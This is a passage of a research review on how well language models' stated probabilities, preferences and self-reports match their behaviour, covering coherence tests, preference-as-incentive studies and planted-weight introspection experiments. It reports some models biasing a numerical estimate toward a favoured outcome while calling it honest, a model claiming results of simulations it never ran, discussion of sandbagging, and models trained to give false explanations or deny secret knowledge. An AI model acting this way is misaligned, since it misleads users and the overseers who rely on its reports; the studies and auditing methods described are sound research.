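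Passing the test does not confirm that a model acts on the probability it states. Consider again a model that always acts on half its stated probability. It would treat all patients at a stated 30% alike and diagnose more often as the number rose, so it would pass, and the fit would attribute different preferences to it. A capable deceiver could also pass, by reporting a consistently distorted number or by acting on the false number for as long as the test lasted. Yamin and colleagues give an even simpler example, an agent that would pass by stating random numbers and taking random actions.

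### Sixteen tests on diagnosis

Yamin and colleagues used four diagnosis tasks. The heart disease task came from hospital records and the diabetes task from survey data. For infant crying and childhood fever, they used *Bayesian networks* built by a pediatrician. These networks map how symptoms and causes depend on one another, with a probability for each link. The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 patients per task, five times each.

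In one context window, a model received a description of a patient and gave a probability. In another, it received the same description and reported whether it could make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. An answer that it could not decide counted as deferring. The prompt didn't specify how to weigh missed cases against false alarms, so any weighting came from the model.

They measured insufficiency in two ways. The first was *conditional mutual information*, which is how much the true outcome helps predict the action once the stated probability is known. It is zero if sufficiency holds. For the second, they trained a statistical model to predict the action from the stated probability, then added the outcome as an input and recorded the percentage fall in *log loss*, a penalty that grows as the predicted probability of what happened gets smaller. For the 200 patients in the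 example above, the mutual information would be 0.055 and the fall in log loss 8%.

| Model | Heart disease | Infant crying | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.145 / 16.4% | 0.223 / 14.8% | 0.145 / 12.7% | 0.019 / 2.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.075 / 4.2% | 0.190 / 11.5% | 0.094 / 4.7% | 0.046 / 0.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.072 / 3.0% | 0.422 / 0.6% | 0.329 / 8.4% | 0.270 / 12.3% |
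| DeepSeek R1 | 0.068 / 4.5% | 0.175 / 0.9% | 0.206 / 22.8% | 0.035 / −2.4% |

*Each cell gives the mutual information, then the fall in log loss.*

All sixteen combinations fail when measured by mutual information, and twelve clearly fail when measured by the fall in log loss, where the failures range from trivial to large. With more reasoning, GPT-5's fall in log loss was smaller on every task. Yamin and colleagues conclude that stated probabilities are often close to sufficient, but that anyone relying on them should check the particular model and task.

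The two measures sometimes disagree badly. DeepSeek on infant crying has more mutual information than GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on fever, but the outcome improves the prediction by only 0.9% for DeepSeek, compared with 12.7% for GPT-5. The disagreement is larger for Llama on infant crying, where the mutual information is 0.422 but the outcome reduces log loss by only 0.6%. With three possible actions, a well-fitted predictor's log loss starts at no more than 1.10, so this mutual information should allow a reduction of at least 38%, if it is in the usual natural-log units. At least one of these estimates must therefore be far off. The mutual information may be too high, because the 1,000 answers per task cover only 200 outcomes, and a chance link between one patient's outcome and the model's action can count five times. The prediction test may also have missed a real link.

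Yamin and colleagues then gave the predictor the patient's details as well as the stated probability. Adding the outcome still improved predictions in twelve of the sixteen cases, though usually by less. They take this as inconsistency that the details don't explain, but it more likely means that the predictor had not made full use of the details and was using the outcome as a rough summary of them. The model had no other information about the patient, so the outcome couldn't tell a predictor that had made full use of the details anything more about the model's action.

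Noise in the stated numbers probably explains part of the original failures. When the models answered the same question repeatedly, their probabilities had an average standard deviation of 9.7 percentage points.

### Monotonicity in the same data

To test monotonicity, Yamin and colleagues grouped patients by stated probability and compared the actions two at a time. For example, among patients whom the model either diagnosed or deferred, the share it diagnosed should not fall as the stated probability rises from one group to the next.

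| Pair of actions | Combinations with no significant violation | Violations in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 15 of 16 | Llama on diabetes (50% of comparisons) |
| Yes or defer | 12 of 16 | Llama on diabetes (33%) and fever (10%), DeepSeek on heart disease (20%) and diabetes (10%) |
| Defer or no | 11 of 16 | DeepSeek on heart disease and fever (30% each), GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on fever (30%) and crying (10%), Llama on crying (10%) |

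Most of these rates are multiples of 10%, as they would be with five groups, which form ten pairs. A rate of 10% would then mean one pair was in violation. GPT-5 with high reasoning had no violations on any task.

Comparing actions in pairs, unlike the general condition, assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which here means that the option of deferring doesn't change the odds between "yes" and "no". Buchanan and Foster's models did worst on this rule. Violations that involve deferral may therefore come from how models treat a third option, so they are weak evidence against the stated probabilities.

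On infant crying, GPT-5 with high reasoning passed the monotonicity test but had an 11.5% fall in log loss. Its stated probabilities ranked the patients consistently with its decisions, but apparently left out some of the information it used to decide.

### Does the number depend on the task?

A model's belief about a patient should not depend on how someone will use it. Yamin and colleagues told the models how they would score the answers, then asked for the same probabilities again. GPT-5's and DeepSeek's answers typically changed by 6 to 11 percentage points, about as much as they varied when the same question was repeated. Llama's answers changed by about 22 points.

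One of the scoring rules penalized answers by their absolute distance from the outcome, which rewards exaggeration. For a patient with a 30% chance of illness, answering 30% gives an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, while answering 0% gives 0.30. A model minimizing its expected penalty would have answered 0% or 100% for everyone. GPT-5 and DeepSeek did not, which is mild evidence that they were reporting an estimate, though they may have ignored the sentence about scoring. All the models' answers changed more when they were told to reason in a Bayesian way, with average changes ranging from 14 points for GPT-5 to 27 for Llama.

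### Coherence among the stated numbers

Sufficiency and monotonicity compare a stated probability with a decision. *Coherence* compares stated probabilities with one another, and no decision is involved.

One requirement is the *law of iterated expectation*. A probability must equal the average of the probabilities the model would give after learning each possible answer to a further question, weighted by how likely each answer is. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of being ill and a 40% chance of being over 65. It also gives a 50% chance of illness if the patient is over 65 and a 10% chance if not. The weighted average is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 26%, which is four points below the 30% it gave directly.

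Yamin and colleagues ran this check on the same diagnosis tasks. The language models' gaps were usually much larger than those of a simple statistical model trained on the true probabilities. No language model was consistently best, and those that did well on the decision tests did not reliably do better on this check.

A *Dutch book* exploits such inconsistencies through a set of bets, each at odds the agent regards as fair, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. Suppose a model says that a bill has a 60% chance of passing and a 50% chance of failing. If these are fair prices, the model should pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the bill passes, and 50 cents for one worth a dollar if it fails. It then pays $1.10 and gets back $1 whether or not the bill passes. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a set of probabilities is open to a Dutch book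 exactly when no single probability distribution could produce them all.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the guaranteed profit as a measure of incoherence. If *p*ᵢ is the stated probability of event *i*, *b*ᵢ is the amount bet on it (negative for a bet against), and *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the event happens under outcome *j* and 0 otherwise, the measure is

max over bets of [min over outcomes of Σ *b*ᵢ × (*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ)], with Σ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1.

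In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of a share's return, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The parts add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the probability given to the whole. Someone who bet a third of a unit on each part and a third against the whole at these odds would gain a third of that difference, 0.011, whatever the share did. The profit also measures how far the three answers are from being coherent, since at least one of them would have to change by at least 0.011 to make them so.

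### How incoherent are the models?

Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed share and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, and asked about each event in a separate session. They did this for 100 combinations of share and date.

The average guaranteed profit ran from 0.002 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making the answers coherent would typically require changing at least one of them by 0.2 percentage points for the first model and by 20 points for the second. Accuracy varied much less, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but neither property guarantees the other. For example, Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster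 can be perfectly coherent while being certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%.

They tested gpt-oss-120b further, and small changes to the prompt made large differences:

- Listing how often past returns had fallen in each range reduced incoherence, but telling the model to count them itself and start from the result increased it.
- Naming the company increased incoherence a little, and adding a real headline about it increased it a lot.
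- Irrelevant remarks from the user, such as having had coffee or having a phone battery at 70%, increased it too. The worst were a cheerful "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and a gut feeling of 70% from someone who admitted to knowing little about forecasting. Irrelevant details could multiply the profit by about ten.

Events that linked two shares or two days also made the answers less coherent, even when the number of questions stayed the same. Random variation was not the main cause of this model's incoherence, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs.

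When Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one prompt, the incoherence almost vanished. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same contrast with questions about future events. They checked whether probabilities that should sum to one did so, whether a narrower event got a higher probability than a broader one that included it, and whether two descriptions of one event got the same number. Across separate chats, for most combinations of model and rule, the probabilities broke the rule in more than half the scenarios. Within one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one.

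Filbry and colleagues suggest that the separate chats lack a shared representation, and that the models can apply the rules of probability when they see their earlier answers. That seems right, but it makes coherence within one chat weaker evidence of belief. A model that has just written 60% for one side of a question can get 40% for the other by subtraction, without using any belief about the event.

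### Coherence after new evidence

A model's probabilities should also be consistent over time. If a model states a probability before seeing some evidence, and states how likely that evidence would be under each hypothesis, Bayes' rule determines what probability it should state afterwards. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measure the *information processing gap*, the distance between the model's actual update and the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's own numbers. They tried several ways of having models take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while with others the models seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, which often did better on practical tasks than exact Bayesian calculation.

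Calculating correctly from a model's stated numbers can give a worse answer than asking it directly. In an invented case, a model puts the chance of an illness at 30% and says that a test is positive for 80% of ill patients and 40% of healthy ones. After a positive result, Bayes' rule gives 0.24/(0.24 + 0.28), or 46%. Asked directly, the model says 60%, which is inconsistent with its stated numbers. But if the test is really positive for only 20% of healthy patients, the correct answer is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. The direct answer is then closer than the calculated one, which relied on the wrong rate for healthy patients. Chen and colleagues conclude that their models' stated pictures of the world were wrong in ways that their direct answers partly avoided. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) notes that the gap between the direct and calculated answers measures fit with the stated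 prior and likelihoods, not closeness to the truth.

The law of iterated expectation also means that a rational agent can't predict which way new evidence will move its beliefs. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* applied this standard to models that choose experiments. Later updates were better calibrated than earlier ones, which suggests that the first results replaced most of the models' prior beliefs.

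Other failures to update come from a lack of calculation. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds of fictional proteins, gave models every probability they needed, and asked them to identify a protein from a series of experiments. Without reasoning, the models updated poorly, although the newer ones often picked the right protein and gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B did as well as an exact calculation. On a harder version that needed simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had not run, but it matched the exact calculation once it could run code. Larger models also seem to update better. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.906 between the logarithm of a model's size and how closely its updates followed Bayes' theorem.

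### Acting on incoherent numbers

The model that gave the bill a 60% chance of passing and a 50% chance of failing might act on both numbers. It would buy the first ticket at 55 cents, because 55 is less than 60, and the second at 48 cents, because 48 is less than 50. It would then have paid $1.03 for a guaranteed $1, even though each purchase was right given the probability it had stated. Checking for sufficiency and monotonicity would not reveal this problem, because those checks compare each decision only with the probability stated for the same question.

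A model could equally show the opposite combination, working out all its stated probabilities from one consistent table but diagnosing patients from some detail that the table leaves out. It would be immune to Dutch books but would fail on sufficiency. Anyone using a model's stated probability to predict its next decision should therefore test sufficiency and monotonicity. Coherence matters more for combining several of its answers, for instance by multiplying the chance of a disease by the chance that a treatment works.

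## Do recovered values predict what the model does in other tasks?

A recovered value has *predictive validity* if it predicts the model's behaviour in tasks other than those used to estimate it. Researchers can test an exchange rate for this even though no outcome in the world could show that the rate was wrong.

Suppose a fitted set of utilities puts saving giant pandas far above saving cockroaches. Predicting held-out comparisons from the same questionnaire, as Mazeika and colleagues did, shows only that one scale fits the answers to one kind of question. Smolin and Wilder went a little further by predicting from one wording of a decision to another, though the decision itself stayed the same. A more demanding test is whether the model recommends panda conservation to a user with money to give away, since the ranking would have to carry over to a new question. An even harder test is whether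 the model writes a better essay when a winning essay would pay for panda conservation, because the prize would have to change how well the model works.

### Similar choices

Even when two tasks both involve choices, values recovered from one may not predict behaviour in the other. The weights that Abels and colleagues estimated from one-off tests did not consistently account for choices in their games. Estimates from one game predicted choices in another much better. Although these estimates did not use the models' instructions, they generally predicted choices at least as well as assuming that each model acted almost optimally on the values it had been told to hold.

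*AI Revealed Preferences* uses what models write freely to predict which questions they will choose to answer. The researchers let 20 models write about anything they liked, then used a language model to devise questions that would call for similar writing. When the models had to pick one of two questions and answer it, nearly all preferred these questions to every category of real questions from Quora. This preference may partly reflect style, because a language model wrote the new questions and the models also preferred well-written questions.

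The models also ranked question types similarly, with a median correlation of about 0.79 between pairs of models, so one model's ranking would predict another's choices fairly well. To show that they have measured something particular to a model, researchers should check that its own ranking predicts its behaviour better than another model's ranking does.

### Advice and refusals

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on 72 possible recipients of donations. They did not name the models or the recipients. They recovered each model's preferences both by asking about each of the 2,556 pairs five times and by having the model rank 36 of the recipients directly. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 or 0.92 in every model. They then measured other behaviour in separate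 conversations.

| Behaviour | Rank correlation with preference |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to give $1,000 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing less often to give such advice | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions correctly when the prize goes to the recipient | 0.64, 0.55, 0.15, −0.10 and −0.24 |

The correlations for advice are very high, but they are weak evidence of what the models want. The pairwise question was which recipient "has the most positive impact on the world", and the ranking question was which one was best for the world. A model with no preferences of its own would still have reason to recommend the recipients it judged most effective. The prompt for dividing the money even included an instruction to give larger amounts to "more useful" recipients. These results show that the models' judgements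 about effectiveness are stable across conversations, but the results would be the same whether or not the models cared about the outcome.

Refusals are harder to explain in this way, because the user wanted an answer in every case. Slama and colleagues counted how many attempts it took to get a valid answer, up to a limit of 100. All five models refused more often when the choice involved recipients they ranked low, and pairs of low-ranked recipients produced more refusals than the recipients' separate effects would suggest. But the rankings explained only 5% to 31% of the variation in attempts between queries. The high correlations come from combining all the queries that involve a recipient, so they can't be used to predict a single refusal with much confidence.

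In a cleaner test of advice, the model is supposed to leave its preferences out. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models rate how much they liked each of 100 leisure activities, from 0 to 100. In new conversations, a group of friends asked the model to choose between two of the activities completely at random. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. The correlation fell to 0.53 when the model could consult a clock and to 0.14 when it could toss a coin. It often checked the clock before deciding which times stood for which activity.

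Here the recovered value predicted choices that should not have depended on it, but it may not measure how much the model likes each activity. Betley and colleagues also asked how good each activity would be for the user. Those scores were so similar to the first set that the researchers could not rule out that the model was trying to help the friends.

### Accuracy when a prize depends on it

Slama and colleagues next asked whether the models worked better for recipients they preferred. A user said that a correct answer would win $1,000 for a particular recipient, then asked a yes-or-no question about a passage. The questions came from BoolQ, a standard reading test, and each model answered 9,427 of them for every recipient.

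Two models were more accurate for recipients they ranked higher. For one of them the correlation was 0.64, although its accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5% between its least and most preferred recipients, or about 64 extra correct answers. With so many questions per recipient, even a tiny difference in accuracy can produce a clear ordering. A third model tended to do worse for recipients it preferred, but the effect was statistically significant only on a second, smaller set of questions. The other two models showed no clear relation.

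Slama and colleagues also gave the models 53 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 16 from Cybench, which tests hacking skills. They compared each model's five favourite recipients with its five least favourite and found no significant difference on either test. They acknowledge that these tests could easily have missed a small effect. Each model made 800 attempts at the Cybench tasks. If 80% succeeded, the standard error of the difference could be as large as 2.8 percentage points, several times the effect on the reading questions.

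One reason to care about these results is *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Slama and colleagues note that they did not measure sandbagging. They also kept written reasoning to a minimum, so the models had little opportunity to plan it.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, chose tasks on which models could visibly do better or worse. They first used Thurstone's method to fit utilities for seven models in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

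The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese passages into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Each task appeared once with an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and once with one from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two entries without seeing the outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman used the same procedure to test three other changes to the prompt.

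| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won, leaving out ties |
|---|---|
| A high-utility outcome instead of a low-utility one | 51.2% |
| An appeal for maximum effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in describing the writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average benefit from a preferred outcome is at most about a seventh of the benefit from the appeal. The judges also tied on more than half of these pairs. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. Letting the models reason before writing essays did not change this.

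The outcomes differed greatly. In the religion domain, for example, a typical ranking ran from 1,000 people saved at the top to one person saved at the bottom. If a thousandfold difference in lives saved does not improve an essay, the much smaller differences between groups are unlikely to.

The one exception was the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps in utility, where the preferred side won 57.3% of the time. According to the researchers' post about the study, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, this came entirely from the policy domain and seems to reflect worse writing for disliked policies, because well-liked policies did no better than an unspecified outcome. The models' lowest-ranked policies included a national ban on abortion and wider use of the death penalty.

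A reader of the post objected that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes changed the models' writing in the same prompts, and that their written reasoning rarely expressed suspicion. The second point is stronger, because a request to help fund bioweapons could disturb a model's writing even if the model thought the competition was fictional.

### Evidence that values can affect effort

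In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues told models to send a small amount of Bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error. They counted each model's attempts before it gave up, and separately asked it how much it would like a donation to that recipient. The correlation between liking and attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 16 recipients, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the result is clear only for Claude.

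Another of their experiments used an incentive similar to Zhou and Ackerman's. A user asked how many spots all living giraffes have in total and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was below 40 million, and to a bad cause otherwise. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then revised its assumptions to get 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million, while repeatedly describing its estimates as honest. Across the experiment, most models gave different estimates depending on which side of the threshold helped the good cause.

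Betley and colleagues inferred the preference for good causes from this bias, so the experiment does not test whether a value recovered in another task predicts behaviour. It suggests why an incentive might work in one task and fail in another. A model can determine the outcome of the bet by changing a number, but a slightly better essay might still lose the competition.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) reports a link between stated motivation and performance in five older models. The models rated their motivation for many tasks from 0 to 100, and other models judged their work. Ratings given before the task had a correlation of 0.33 with overall quality, and ratings given after it had a correlation of 0.41. But these correlations compare different tasks, so they could partly reflect task difficulty. One low-rated task was counting from one to a billion,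 which no model could do well regardless of effort. Zhou and Ackerman avoid this problem by changing only the outcome. When Nahum and colleagues added encouraging text to the same tasks, stated motivation rose every time, but performance did not improve consistently.

### Four explanations for a null result

Slama and colleagues' rankings agreed across two methods and predicted advice in separate conversations, so they are unlikely to be artefacts of the questionnaire. They might still be judgements about what is good, which need not motivate the model to do anything. Zhou and Ackerman did not test whether the utilities they recovered predicted a different kind of choice, so those utilities could still be artefacts of the questionnaire.

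Alternatively, the values may be real but not affect how much effort the model makes. The appeal for maximum effort made the incident reports about 66 words longer and their vocabulary more varied, but it may have worked by telling the model what kind of text the user wanted. A model could prefer that more lives be saved and still have no habit of writing longer reports when lives are at stake. The Bitcoin result is evidence against a general version of this explanation, at least for Claude.

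On some tasks, a model's values may be unable to affect its performance. Zhou and Ackerman found that even their strongest appeal for effort did not raise scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, so a null result on such tests would mean little. This could explain the results on GAIA and Cybench, where Slama and colleagues had no comparable check, but not the results on the writing tasks, where the appeal clearly improved performance.

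Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may keep their performance steady whoever benefits. In Zhou and Ackerman's tasks, the models were able to write better than they usually did, so training could at most have kept their writing at its usual standard. Harmful outcomes made the writing worse, but training to avoid harm may also have caused this.

Given these explanations, Zhou and Ackerman's conclusion that such preferences do not act as incentives remains well supported for writing quality in the seven models they tested. It is less well supported for persistence, and for the leading models that Betley and colleagues used.

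A single experiment could separate the explanations by using the same models and outcomes throughout. Researchers would fit each model's utilities to its questionnaire answers, then let it use a tool to fund one of two outcomes. They would count how often it retries when a payment to an assigned outcome fails, and compare its writing when different outcomes are at stake. They would repeat the tests on versions of one model with different amounts of helpfulness training.

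| Explanation | Do utilities predict which outcome it funds? | Do they predict retries and writing quality? |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact of the questionnaire | No | No |
| Real, but does not govern effort | Yes | No, in any version |
| No room in the task | Yes | Yes, but only in tasks where an appeal for effort also works |
| Training holds performance constant | Yes | Yes, but less in versions with more helpfulness training |

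Versions with little training may follow instructions too poorly for a fair comparison. Researchers would therefore need to confirm that asking each version to try hard improves its work before they interpret a finding that the outcome has no effect.

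## Do the methods recover quantities that researchers have planted?

When a recovered utility fails to predict a model's effort, the cause could be either the method or the model, because nobody knows the utility's true value. Researchers can remove this doubt by training a value they have chosen, called a *planted quantity*, into a model and checking whether the method recovers it.

In the usual design, researchers draw weights at random and train a model on choices that follow from them, without showing it the weights. They then estimate the weights from the model's new choices and ask the model to state them in a fresh context window. This gives planted, implied and stated weights for the same decision.

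### Recovering two weights

Suppose a model chooses flats for a fictional character by size and noise, each measured from 0 to 1. The planted weights are 100 for size and −50 for noise, so a flat's score is 100 × size − 50 × noise, and every training example picks the flat with the higher score. To recover the weights, the researcher fits a regression to the model's new choices:

log-odds(choose A) = *b*₁ × (difference in size) + *b*₂ × (difference in noise).

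The model picks flat A 88% of the time when A is larger by 0.5 and equally noisy, so the log-odds are 2 and *b*₁ is 2/0.5, or 4. It picks A 27% of the time when A is noisier by 0.5 and the same size, so the log-odds are −1 and *b*₂ is −1/0.5, or −2. Choices determine only the ratio of the weights, so the researcher rescales both to make the larger one 100, which recovers the planted weights of 100 and −50. As a check, the model should pick A half the time when A is larger by 0.25 and noisier by 0.5, because the two effects cancel.

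If the model then states weights of 80 and −10, both signs are right, but size counts eight times as much as noise instead of twice as much.

### Weights for a hundred characters

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) planted weights in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They gave each of 100 characters one kind of decision, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. Each kind of decision had five attributes, with random weights between −100 and 100. They trained the models on 50 choices per character, had them make 50 new ones, and used regression to estimate the weights implied by the new choices. To get the stated weights, they presented ten more decisions per character and asked only how heavily the model was weighting each attribute, so the model never wrote down a choice from which it could have worked out the answer.

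| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted and implied weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Implied and stated weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Implied weights and those stated by the untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Implied and stated weights, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row is good evidence for the regression, because the correlation would have been lower if the model had failed to learn the weights or the regression had failed to estimate them. The third row shows that the stated weights did not come mainly from common sense. An untrained model can predict that most people like high ceilings, but the planted weights were as likely to favour low ones.

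A correlation of 0.54 is well above chance but leaves a lot of error. If both sets of weights roughly follow bell curves centred on zero, the stated weight has the right sign about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Noise in the regression can explain only part of the error. Even if noise alone kept the first correlation below 1, removing it would raise GPT-4o's 0.54 to only about 0.64.

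The correlations are also weak evidence about exchange rates. Stated weights of 80, 5 and 40 correlate perfectly with true weights of 100, −50 and 20, even though the second stated weight has the wrong sign and the ratios between the stated weights are wrong.

For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to state the planted weights of half the characters, then tested them on the other half. Reports also improved for 100 new characters with no planted weights, where the models relied on their own ideas of what each character would want. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. The best result they cite for people is about 0.80.

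This training may have taught the models how to use the scale, though it could not have supplied the answers for the new characters. A model asked how heavily it weights price might answer 80 because price matters a lot, when the regression gives −80 because a higher price makes the character less likely to choose an option. Examples with many negative weights would correct that mistake without giving the model any better access to its own decisions. Comparing the weights without their signs would show how much of the gain came from this correction.

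### Acting on weights before reporting them

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open models, which let them save copies, called checkpoints, during training. They trained the models only on choices. At checkpoint 1,000, Qwen3 32B's implied weights correlated at 0.82 with the planted ones, but its stated weights correlated at only 0.25 with the implied ones. By checkpoint 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

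At the earlier checkpoint, a researcher who asked the model for its weights would have learned little, but 16 choices per character gave a good estimate of them. This small number of choices was enough partly because Atkinson and colleagues recorded the probability of each choice, as Sun and Zhang did with nappies.

The early failure may apply only to immediate answers. When Atkinson and colleagues let the same checkpoints reason before answering, the weights they stated were fairly accurate throughout training. A model that reasons first could write out some imaginary choices and infer its weights from them. The finding comes from a single training run, so it needs repeating.

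Model size affected reports much more than choices. Qwen3 models from 4 to 32 billion parameters all learned to choose well, but only the largest began to report its new weights. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with negative correlations, meaning they tended to report the reverse of what they acted on. Atkinson and colleagues cannot fully explain this. In a smaller set of runs with Gemma 4, accurate reports again appeared only in the larger model, which has 31 billion parameters. In these runs, however, reports either improved together with choices or stayed poor, so accurate reports do not always develop later than good choices.

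To find where the weights were stored, Atkinson and colleagues removed the trained changes from Qwen3 32B one layer at a time. In this 64-layer model, the later checkpoint, which reported accurately, depended on layers five or six places earlier than the other checkpoint did. They then controlled the location directly in Qwen3 14B, which had failed to report its weights when they trained all 40 layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more accurate. Training only later layers left the correlation near zero or negative, so the improvement did not come simply from changing fewer layers. Their explanation is that the model's existing machinery for putting things into words can use the weights only if they are available early enough.

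### Is an accurate report introspection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call Plunkett and colleagues' finding "the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature", but doubt that it shows introspection. They require that the report depend on internal states that the input alone does not reveal, and that the model represent those states as its own rather than merely being influenced by them. Random weights and separate context windows address the first condition well. They leave the second open, because training on Macbeth's choices could also have taught the model that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, a fact it could then recall when asked, much as it would recall the plot of the play.

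Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their design also makes it plausible, since the weights belong to a hundred characters and the model is never asked about its own preferences.

An experiment by Singh and colleagues shows how an accurate report can have the wrong source. Earlier work had found that models can sometimes detect when researchers alter their activations. Singh and colleagues added trials that used a prompt, rather than altered activations, to make the model obsessed with a topic. Under one wording, Llama 3.1 70B correctly identified 40% of the altered activations and attributed 38% to the prompt. The model may have detected that something was unusual without identifying what it was.

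*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* interprets the evidence on trained preferences more favourably. It cites an experiment in which researchers made a model risk-seeking by adding one fixed set of numbers to its activations, and the model still described itself as risk-seeking. Such a small change is unlikely to have also stored a separate fact about the model. However, numbers that push a model towards risky choices could also push it towards the word "risky", without any self-monitoring.

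Atkinson and colleagues tested whether a model's choices and reports share a cause. They made 32 pairs of models by training small additions to the two checkpoints of Qwen3 32B. Both models in a pair learned the same new character's choices, but only the one built on the later checkpoint accurately reported the weights behind those choices. For each model, they estimated how much every part of the addition contributed to choosing and to reporting. They then measured the similarity between the two patterns, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others.

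They also kept only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the addition's effect. This is more direct evidence of a shared cause than the similarity scores, because it comes from changing the model and observing the result.

Every accurate reporter in this comparison was built on the later checkpoint and every inaccurate one on the earlier, so other differences between the checkpoints may have affected similarity. When Atkinson and colleagues compared 100 characters within the earlier checkpoint, similarity and accuracy correlated at only 0.197, with a 95% interval from 0.006 to 0.375. The similarity scores also overlap too much to identify an individual model as an accurate reporter.

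If the result holds, it counts against the idea that the model's choices and reports come from separate sources that happen to match. It does not rule out a stored fact about Macbeth that the model consults for both tasks, and it does not meet Singh and colleagues' second condition. The evidence against separate sources matters most for measurement, because a separately stored fact could become outdated if later training changed the choices, whereas a shared source should change both. Researchers could test this by retraining Macbeth's choices on new weights and checking whether the reports change too.

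### Models trained to mislead or deny

Researchers can also plant a disagreement between a model's explanation and its behaviour. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to use hidden rules to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Each rule used one to four of the facts, with thresholds for the numerical ones. Some models learned to explain their real rule, some to give a false explanation based on entirely different facts, and some learned no explanation. Another language model then saw ten of a model's decisions and tried to predict the rest.

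When the model's explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any method of looking inside the model. When they were false or missing, the best internal methods improved predictions by only 3 to 5 percentage points over predictions made from the ten decisions alone. A rule with four facts can have 15 splits, so ten yes-or-no answers could not determine all of its thresholds, and a researcher may learn which facts matter without learning the thresholds.

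In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge and deny having it. One family of models gave hints about a secret word, another followed a concealed instruction, and a third answered as if it knew the user's gender. On tasks that required the secret, the trained models did about as well as ordinary models that had been told it, so they clearly had the knowledge they denied.

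Other language models then acted as auditors and tried to guess the secrets. Many of the methods that Cywiński and colleagues gave the auditors beat simple baselines, including some that used only the text the audited models produced. The audited models' denials were therefore poor evidence that they lacked the knowledge, which the auditors could recover at least some of the time. These models would also suit the fairer test of list experiments suggested earlier, because the researchers know both the truth and the denial.

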